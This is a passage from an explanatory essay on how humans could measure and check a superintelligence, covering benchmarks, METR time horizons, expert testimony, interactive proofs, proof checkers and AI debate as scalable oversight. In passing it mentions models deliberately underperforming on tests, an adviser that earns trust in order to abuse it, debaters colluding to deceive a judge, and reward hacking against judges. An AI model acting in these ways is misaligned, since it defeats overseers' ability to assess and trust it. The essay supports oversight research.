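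Yampolskiy uses several other similar results to argue that some of a superintelligence's decisions could not be explained even in principle. He matches decisions with statements about numbers, and explanations with proofs. Since Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given system, Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But the matching need not preserve meaning, as he concedes, and this undermines his argument. A restaurant could match its dishes with statements about numbers, some of them unprovable, without making any dish harder to explain.

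He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind that has more. But understanding something does not require a separate mental state for each state it can be in. A child can understand how a mechanical counter with a hundred dials works, even though the counter can show 10¹⁰⁰ different numbers.

A third argument compares types of machine. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot check whether the brackets match in expressions of unlimited depth, because it can only count up to a fixed limit. More powerful machines can, and Yampolskiy suggests that a superintelligence would be like a more powerful type of machine. But a person who loses count can keep a tally on paper, and a superintelligence would have finite memory too. Yampolskiy in effect acknowledges both points, saying that the superintelligence's memory would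 only seem infinite to us and that people would belong to the same class as the superintelligence if they had infinite time.

His claim is therefore about practical limits. In that form it is more plausible and doesn't need the theorems. A machine might find an explanation with a trillion steps and check it in seconds, while a person reading one step a second would need 31,700 years. If nobody could shorten the explanation or divide it into parts, people could not understand it in practice. Such explanations are longer than the ones anyone can follow, but shorter than the infinite or astronomically long ones that even a superintelligence could not produce.

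None of these theorems establishes how many of a superintelligence's decisions would fall into that middle range. Yampolskiy writes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable, which would put nearly all of the decisions in that range. But in his own example, the chess engine's queen sacrifice, the explanation is both accurate and understandable.

### Noise from the outside

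Like Deutsch, Hutter assumes that the human mind is a computation that a suitable machine could reproduce, but he expects that "outsiders", ordinary humans watching from the physical world, will eventually be unable to comprehend a society of superintelligences. He imagines a virtual society of "insiders" who live as software on a fixed amount of matter, which they keep turning into more efficient computers.

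At first, outsiders record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion, falling steadily further behind. Eventually their instruments can't keep up, and the outsiders can measure only statistical properties, such as heat. Hutter doubts they would still connect what they saw with intelligence. He compares their situation to watching a black hole from a safe distance.

Speed alone would cause this. A patient historian could still understand whatever the outsiders had recorded before their instruments failed, as with Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner.

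Hutter adds an argument from information theory. Insiders would have good reasons to compress their data, and a perfectly compressed message is indistinguishable from random noise. He suggests that a society of increasing intelligence might therefore look more and more like noise from outside. He also mentions a library that contains every possible book, which has no information content because "every possible book" describes it completely.

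Compressed data look like noise only to someone without the program that unpacks them. Much of today's internet traffic is compressed and encrypted, so anyone tapping a cable would see nearly random digits, even though the people at either end can read each other's messages. Perfect compression also removes the redundancy that lets a receiver detect errors, so real systems add some back. A society that thinks some thoughts and not others does not resemble the library, which contains every possible book.

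The argument therefore shows how little outsiders could learn by eavesdropping. It doesn't apply to insiders who want outsiders to understand them, and Hutter allows that insiders may decide to slow down and talk to outsiders at the fastest rate a human can absorb. He thinks this would work only for a while, because a human brain can take in only so much. But that limit would not stop the insiders from explaining the few decisions that mattered most to them.

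## How to measure an ability greater than one's own

People who cannot follow a superintelligence's reasoning may still want to know how far ahead of them it is. An exam can't show this, because the people who write it have to know the answers. A candidate who knows everything they know would get the same full marks as one who knows far more.

### Two candidates with full marks

Psychologists developed item response theory for testing people, and *Position* (2025) calls it "the bedrock for contemporary AI evaluations". It places candidates and questions on a single scale. As *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains, this separates the difficulty of a test from the ability of whoever takes it. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

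P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Without guessing, a candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. The Elo formula has the same shape, with a second player in place of the question.

Suppose an exam has twenty questions, each with a difficulty of 0, an a of 1 and a c of 0. A candidate with an ability of 5 answers each question correctly 99.3 per cent of the time and has an 87 per cent chance of full marks. For a candidate with an ability of 8, the chance of full marks is 99 per cent, so the two will usually tie. One extra question with a difficulty of 6.5 would separate them better than the other twenty together, since the weaker candidate has an 18 per cent chance of answering it correctly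 and the stronger one 82 per cent. Without it, an examiner cannot estimate the ability of a candidate with full marks, because a higher ability always fits a perfect score better.

Somebody has to write that extra question, and an examiner with an ability of 3 would answer it correctly about one time in 34. But examiners can spend months on a question that candidates must answer in minutes, and a panel of specialists knows more than any one of its members. These advantages raise the test's ceiling to roughly what humanity knows.

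Evaluators call a test saturated when the best systems get nearly everything right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a single question as saturated if the three most capable models all answer it correctly, and estimates ability only from the rest. This keeps an ageing test useful for longer, but fewer questions remain with each new model, and those that remain include any with a wrong answer in the key. If the key is wrong for one question in ten, a candidate who is always right scores 90 per cent, while one who makes the same mistakes as the examiners but no others scores 100 per cent.

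The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI tried to build an exam close to the limit of human knowledge, with questions from specialists in many disciplines. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented it at the start of 2025, when the best score on the full set was 8 per cent. Twenty-two months later, in November 2026, Anthropic announced a score of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

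The comparison slightly overstates the newer model's improvement. Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, and the first scores were bound to be low because the organisers had rejected any questions that the leading models of the time could answer. Even so, specialists chose the questions for their difficulty, and a model now answers about three-quarters of them. An exam that is useful for only two years is a poor way to measure an intelligence that is supposed to far exceed our own.

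### Doing without the answers

Competition can measure ability without an examiner, as when Elo ratings rank chess engines that no human could beat. But the opponents have to be fairly close in strength. A player who expects to score one point in a hundred games against one engine would expect one point in a thousand games against another rated 400 points higher, and she might need several hundred games to tell which engine she was playing. Engineers avoid this problem by matching strong engines against each other.

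Ratings, however, rank a player only within a group of opponents, and they cannot distinguish between players who play perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe. Most work also has no winner. If two systems each write a plan for a hospital, somebody has to judge which is better, so the measurement again depends on an examiner.

Some problems need no judge because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, a property called verification asymmetry. It takes a while to discover that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but only one multiplication to confirm it. An examiner can write down a far longer number without knowing its factors and still check whatever a candidate proposes. Anyone can also measure which of two delivery routes is shorter without knowing the shortest possible route. The examiner can make such problems as hard as they like. But they cover only tasks whose answers can be checked this way,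 and a good score may reflect a faster computer more than better thinking.

Unsolved research problems are by definition beyond the examiner's knowledge, and AI systems have recently solved a number of them in mathematics. Solving one is impressive evidence of ability, but failing to solve one means much less, because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is or whether it has a solution at all. Some are still open because generations of mathematicians failed to solve them, and others because hardly anyone tried. If two systems solve different problems, it may be impossible to say which did better. Each problem can also serve as a test only once, since later systems can learn the published solution.

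Forecasts have the advantage that nobody knows the answers in advance. The usual score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave rain an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, and a lower average is better. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they really believe.

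Comparing forecasters takes many questions and a long wait for the outcomes. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 beats one who says 60 by an average of only 0.01 on the Brier score, where lower is better. Luck on a single question is about nine times larger than that, so the difference would become clear only after roughly 340 such independent questions. Chance also limits how well anyone can score, since no forecaster can expect to average better than 0.25 on fair coin tosses. A superintelligence might also score well by making its forecasts come true, and its score would then measure its power as well as its foresight.

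### A score for every possible environment

All these methods measure ability at particular tasks. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure of intelligence in general that would apply to humans, dogs, flies and robots. An examiner cannot tell a rat what its goal is, or assume that a machine understands instructions, so they have the environment convey the goal through rewards. They admit that this does not separate working out what the task is from solving it.

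Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ.

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, again the length of its shortest program in binary digits. Each extra digit halves the environment's weight, so the sum over infinitely many environments stays finite. No human needs to know the best way to act in any of these environments, so the examiner's knowledge doesn't limit how much ability can be measured.

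The weights strongly affect the score. With just three environments, of complexity 2, 5 and 10, the weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that masters the simplest environment and fails completely in the others scores 0.25. An agent that gets half the reward in the simplest and masters the other two scores about 0.16, though most people would probably call it more intelligent.

Legg and Hutter defend the weighting by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Some human intelligence tests also depend on it. In Raven's matrices, for example, the right way to continue a sequence of shapes is the one that fits the simplest pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection is strong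 because the razor is advice about which hypothesis to believe, and it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more. Complexity also depends on the programming language. In a language with a single instruction for "play chess", chess would be one of the simplest environments, and good chess players would rise in the ranking.

However, nobody can compute the measure. The sum has infinitely many terms, and the weights are a deeper problem, because confirming that a program is the shortest one that generates an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running without producing anything, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which of them will eventually finish. People can find shorter and shorter programs, but in general they can't confirm that they have found the shortest.

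Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close they are. They approximated it by testing agents in environments generated by randomly chosen programs. This method works for comparing simple learning programs, but random programs rarely generate environments that resemble a laboratory or a parliament.

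The measure also doesn't account for thinking time. The environment waits for each action, so a speed superintelligence would get the same score as a human who thinks the same way but more slowly.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's research, uses a more practical scale. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), it timed human experts on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. (This is unrelated to an observer's prediction horizon.) In early 2025, the best models had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

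METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then reading off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. The models usually work several times faster than these people.

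A model can fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models are more reliable on much shorter tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person, so that its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50 per cent horizon. By this formula, a model with a horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

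In 2026 METR began to run out of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured how long humans took on only five of them and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 66). She added that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. A test with so few hard tasks left can hardly distinguish a horizon of 12 hours from one of 60. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

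On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

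The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But an error as large as the normal variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of human time are also not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

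Longer tasks will not solve the problem for good, because a task that no human can finish has no human completion time. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so evaluators might instead define the horizon as the length at which a model does no better than people. A LessWrong discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, considers what happens when a model's success rate falls no faster than people's. The two curves may then never cross, which makes the horizon infinite. An infinite horizon would show only that the model had passed the people it was compared with, not by how much.

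### Ahead at one task, behind at the next

METR's original tasks all had clear criteria that a computer could score, but most jobs are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark task lengths with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

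Those ratios may exaggerate the gap. Naam inferred the benchmark lengths from a general index of model capability, and an 80 per cent threshold is sensitive to bad tasks. If more than a fifth of the real tasks at a given length were impossible to complete as set, no system could reach 80 per cent at that length. But the research group Epoch AI also found a gap when it tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Low scores are also ambiguous because a system may deliberately score below its ability.

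The gaps between kinds of work can be just as wide. OpenAI measured its agents on its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs and 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). These tasks all come from one company and largely from one profession. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares a wider range of tasks, including self-driving and using a computer. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

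AI models are still weak at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

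Machines' abilities are so uneven that no single date can mark when they overtake people. Pocket calculators passed people at arithmetic half a century ago, and nobody considered that the singularity. Suppose a system completes 95 per cent of tasks that have an automatic check and 40 per cent of tasks that need judgment, while people complete 70 per cent of both. The system is ahead overall if more than about 55 per cent of the tasks have an automatic check and behind if fewer do, so the result depends on who chooses the mix of tasks.

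A superintelligence would be far ahead at nearly everything, so the mix of tasks used to measure it would hardly matter. The difficulty is telling how close a system has come to that level. Developers find it easiest to train models on tasks that a computer can score, so people have a better chance of staying ahead for longer at tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is slow to appear and hard to define. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Evaluators may therefore be least able to measure the human advantages that last longest.

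## How to check and trust answers one could not have found

Even an accurate measure of ability shows only how often a system is right. Someone about to act on one of its answers needs to know whether that answer is right, and may be unable to work it out alone. In Lamb's 1927 translation of Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises the same problem when he asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. An examiner would have to question the doctor about health and disease, and find out whether his statements were true and his treatments correct. Only another doctor could do that, so Socrates concludes that people can recognise knowledge only in their own craft.

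If he is right, nobody could have good grounds for trusting a superintelligence, because no human would share its craft. But by the same reasoning, patients could never have good grounds for trusting their doctors, and sometimes they clearly do. Someone who cannot judge a diagnosis can still notice that the doctor's patients tend to recover.

### Evidence about the adviser

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Most of these are less useful when the adviser surpasses every human expert.

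Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and "exoteric" if she can. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so she can seldom follow them to the conclusion. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is an inconclusive sign that the first expert has greater expertise, and he warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show good coaching.

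A superintelligence could probably answer every objection a human raised even if its conclusion were false, just as a grandmaster can beat a club player from a worse position. Winning the argument would therefore confirm that it was more capable than the human, but not that its conclusion was true.

The agreement of other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose that if a drug works, an expert has an 80 per cent chance of saying it does, and if it doesn't work, a 20 per cent chance of saying it does. A novice who starts at 50 per cent should move to 80 per cent when one such expert says the drug works, and to 94 per cent when a second independently agrees. If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, she should stay at 80 per cent. Goldman proves that a follower who agrees only some of the time also adds no evidence, as long as he is just as likely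 to agree when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's worry still applies to copies of a single AI system. Asking a thousand copies may catch random errors, but the copies will all share any error that comes from their training. Systems from different companies are more independent, though they learn from much of the same text.

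Credentials have the same limit as exams, since they certify that a candidate has mastered what the examiners know. Evidence about interests is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Nobody can look up an AI system's goals the way a reader can look up a study's sponsor, but knowing how developers trained the system gives some indication of them. For example, a system trained to win users' approval has something like an interest in telling them what they want to hear.

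Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, because a statement that only experts can check (esoteric) can become one that novices can check too (exoteric). His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Few people can check it now, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that an air conditioner works again after a repair. These questions have so many possible wrong answers that luck cannot explain repeated success.

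This is a good answer to Socrates, and it works however able the adviser is. But it covers only questions whose outcomes people eventually see, and it takes many successes to rule out even fairly frequent failure. An adviser that is wrong 1 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of giving 300 correct answers in a row. The record is also evidence about the next answer only if the next question resembles the earlier ones. An adviser that wanted to gain people's trust and abuse it later would have the same record as an honest one until it abused that trust.

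Goldman calls his conclusions "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and recommends giving up on the problem. It also describes the alternative, novices trying to settle the question themselves, as extremely unpromising. That is true of most questions, but some have a shortcut.

### Answers that anyone can check

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2,027,651,281. Trying each prime number in turn takes more than 4,500 divisions. If an adviser proposes 44,021 and 46,061, checking takes only a few lines:

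44,021 × 46,000 = 2,024,966,000

44,021 × 61 = 2,685,281

Total = 2,027,651,281

As numbers grow, finding their prime factors quickly becomes much harder than checking them. Multiplying two 309-digit primes by hand takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, or several weeks' work. No published method would let an ordinary computer recover the two primes from their product within a lifetime.

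How persuasive or honest the adviser is makes no difference to the check, which tests only whether the factors are correct. According to a well-known story, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture in 1903 without saying a word. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, and sat down when the results matched. His audience could be certain he was right without knowing how he had found the factors.

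Computer scientists call the class of questions with this property NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence that a computer can check in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, "Can a van visit these fifty towns in under 2,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because a suitable route is the evidence. The famous P versus NP problem is whether every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find.

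A "no" can be much harder to check. If the adviser says that no such route exists, or that its route is the shortest, there is no known general way to confirm the claim with a short piece of evidence. An adviser might therefore convince people that its plan meets their target, but not that no better plan exists.

### Questioning a stronger mind

People can check more if they can ask questions. Suppose a colour-blind examiner holds two balls that look identical to her, and an adviser says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The adviser can always tell if the balls differ, but can only guess if they don't, and he would guess correctly twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. By repeating the test, she can become almost certain that the balls differ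 without learning which one is red.

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formally defined "interactive proofs", in which a verifier with limited computing power and a supply of random numbers questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim of the relevant kind, and no prover, however clever, may have more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

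Building on others' work, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that every question in a class called PSPACE has an interactive proof. These are the questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. They include all of NP, the difficult "no" answers about routes, and questions about who would win certain board games with perfect play.

The central technique checks an enormous sum without adding it up. A small example uses the formula f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, its four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6, and they add up to 9. Suppose a dishonest prover says that the total is 10:

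1. The verifier asks for the part of the total that belongs to each x, as a formula. The truth is 7x + 1. But its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9, so the prover has to send something else, such as 8x + 1.
2. She picks a random value for x, say 50. The prover's formula gives 401, so he must now defend the claim that f(50, 0) + f(50, 1) = 401. The truth is 351.
3. She asks for f(50, y) as a formula. The truth is 151y + 100, which again gives the wrong total for him, so he sends 201y + 100.
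4. She picks a random value for y, say 7. His formula gives 1,507. She works out f(50, 7) herself, gets 1,157, and knows that he lied.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the lie can go undetected only if she happens to pick the crossing point in one of the rounds. With two variables, she could have added the four values herself. With a hundred, she would have about 10³⁰ values to add, but the questioning would take only a hundred rounds and one calculation at the end. If she picks each number from a million possibilities, a lie about a formula of this kind has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding.

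The theorem applies only if the claim has an exact mathematical form, the prover cannot predict the verifier's random choices, and the verifier does her own arithmetic correctly. An honest prover may also need more computing power than any physical machine could have. The method does not cover exact questions that no general procedure can settle, such as those in Rice's theorem, because they fall outside PSPACE.

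When the conditions hold, the verifier has excellent grounds for accepting an answer, even if she has no idea why it is true. People could therefore have good reason to trust particular answers from a mind they could not comprehend.

### How a proof checker works

A computer can also check an ordinary written proof if someone spells it out in enough detail. Lean, a widely used system for this, has a formal language for statements and proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results.

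For example, Lean defines addition of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) by two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. To prove that 0 + n = n for every n, a user starts with n = 0, where the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. The user then shows that if the statement holds for some n, it also holds for the next number. The second rule gives 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1, which equals n + 1 under the assumption that 0 + n = n. The kernel only has to confirm that each line applies a rule correctly.

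The kernel checks every proof in the same way, no matter who found it or how convincing it looks, even if an AI system found it by a search that nobody understands. Mathematicians relied on such checks for many of the proofs that AI systems found in 2026. The kernel could contain an error, so programmers have written independent checkers. Lean can also list the axioms behind a proof, which reveals whether someone has assumed the conclusion or left a gap.

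A valid proof may still prove the wrong thing. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when all four are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive" when translating it into Lean, the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A system could then produce a correct one-line disproof of a statement nobody meant. The opposite mistake is to include conditions that nothing can satisfy. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true only because there are no such primes.

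The same gap appears when people use proof checkers on software. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of names, and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The company should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input.

These slips are easy to spot in a one-line statement, but a statement in modern mathematics may depend on hundreds of definitions. Even so, people need to understand only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Formal proof checking doesn't help with a claim such as "this plan is good for the patients", because nobody knows how to write that as a formal statement.

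### Two advisers and a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method for questions with no such check. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, who decides between them. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is false, the opponent can point to it, and the judge has to examine only that step.

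*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theoretical result that, with optimal play, debate lets a judge with limited computing time answer any question in PSPACE. Optimal play is a strong assumption, because a dishonest debater may construct an argument so tangled that the opponent knows it contains an error but cannot find it. The theorem also assumes that the judge decides correctly once the dispute has narrowed to a single step, but a human judge may prefer the better speaker.

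Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judges could not, which stood in for a difference in ability. Each question had two possible answers, which the debaters argued over for three rounds. They could support their claims with quotations, which a program checked against the text. For comparison, a single adviser, called a consultant, argued for one answer and took questions from the judge. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time.

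| | No adviser | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This made the judge more accurate with debaters, because the added skill helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side, but less accurate with consultants. Whether persuasiveness helps the judge may therefore depend on whether an equally skilled opponent can reply.

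The judges in this experiment lacked a document that the debaters could quote, and a checked quotation is good evidence even for someone who reasons poorly. A superintelligence's advantage would come mostly from better reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested nine kinds of task, including mathematics, science and logic, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone, and the weakest judge did better alone.

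Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. A lone adviser convinced judges about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent could reply, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

### When the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gave models separate Elo ratings as debaters and as judges, and compared both ratings with the models' general ability. On most of the question sets, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. Encouragingly, this suggests that a judge can keep up with stronger debaters, at least over the range of models tested. But the experiment assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, and advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the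 judge.

Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so a chain of five steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time works only 59 per cent of the time. For debate, they estimated a success rate of 51.7 per cent when the final system is 400 Elo points above the first overseer in general ability, and lower rates for stronger systems. These rates are far too low for overseeing dangerous systems.

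A larger gap in ability between critic and judge can also help, because a stronger critic notices more mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second criticised it, and a weaker third decided whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. Debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

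In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to report the disagreement as testimony instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result makes sense, because a criticism such as "your program fails when the input is 0" is useful when the judge can try it. Further rounds of argument after a single critique brought no measurable improvement.

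*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes this idea further by having the advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. The method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average and is meant for judges much weaker than their advisers. It depends on the advisers disagreeing, since the judge has nothing to examine if both make the same mistake.

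Human judges have preconceptions as well as limited knowledge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a lone consultant produced no improvement.

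The gain is real, but the final accuracy is unimpressive for a choice between two answers. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about one time in eleven. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Letting them discuss the debate first did not help.

Reading the debates helped some AI judges and hurt others. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one. On panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. This fits Goldman's point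 that agreement is worth little without independence.

Even the quality of an argument can be a poor guide to whether its conclusion is correct. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges more often when defending positions the models already held. But in direct comparisons, raters preferred the arguments models made against their own positions, particularly for clarity and relevance. The questions were matters of opinion, so the experiment could not show which kind of argument was more often correct.

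In most of these studies, researchers prompted models to debate. Developers would also like to train models on the judge's verdicts, which would reward the models for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training by debate reduced "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. But it concludes that, with current methods, models will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. Its judge and debaters were also similar kinds of model, and it warns that humans judging a superhuman system might fail in different ways.

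### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. In much important work, nobody knows the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies one such task, deciding which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. If AI systems are to do more of this research, someone has to judge their ideas before anyone spends months on them.

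Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of the others only 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. After the discussions, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart.

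Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the labels on 77 per cent of these pairs, based on comparing each label with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set it. They found that the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 per cent of the labels. The other models did no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

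The test is small, and a model's score could easily be ten points too high or too low. A reader of *TASTE* objected on LessWrong that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models did little thinking and could not search the web. The 77 per cent also applies only to pairs that at least one researcher found clear-cut. The experts agreed so little on ordinary pairs that a model's agreement with them would have shown almost nothing.

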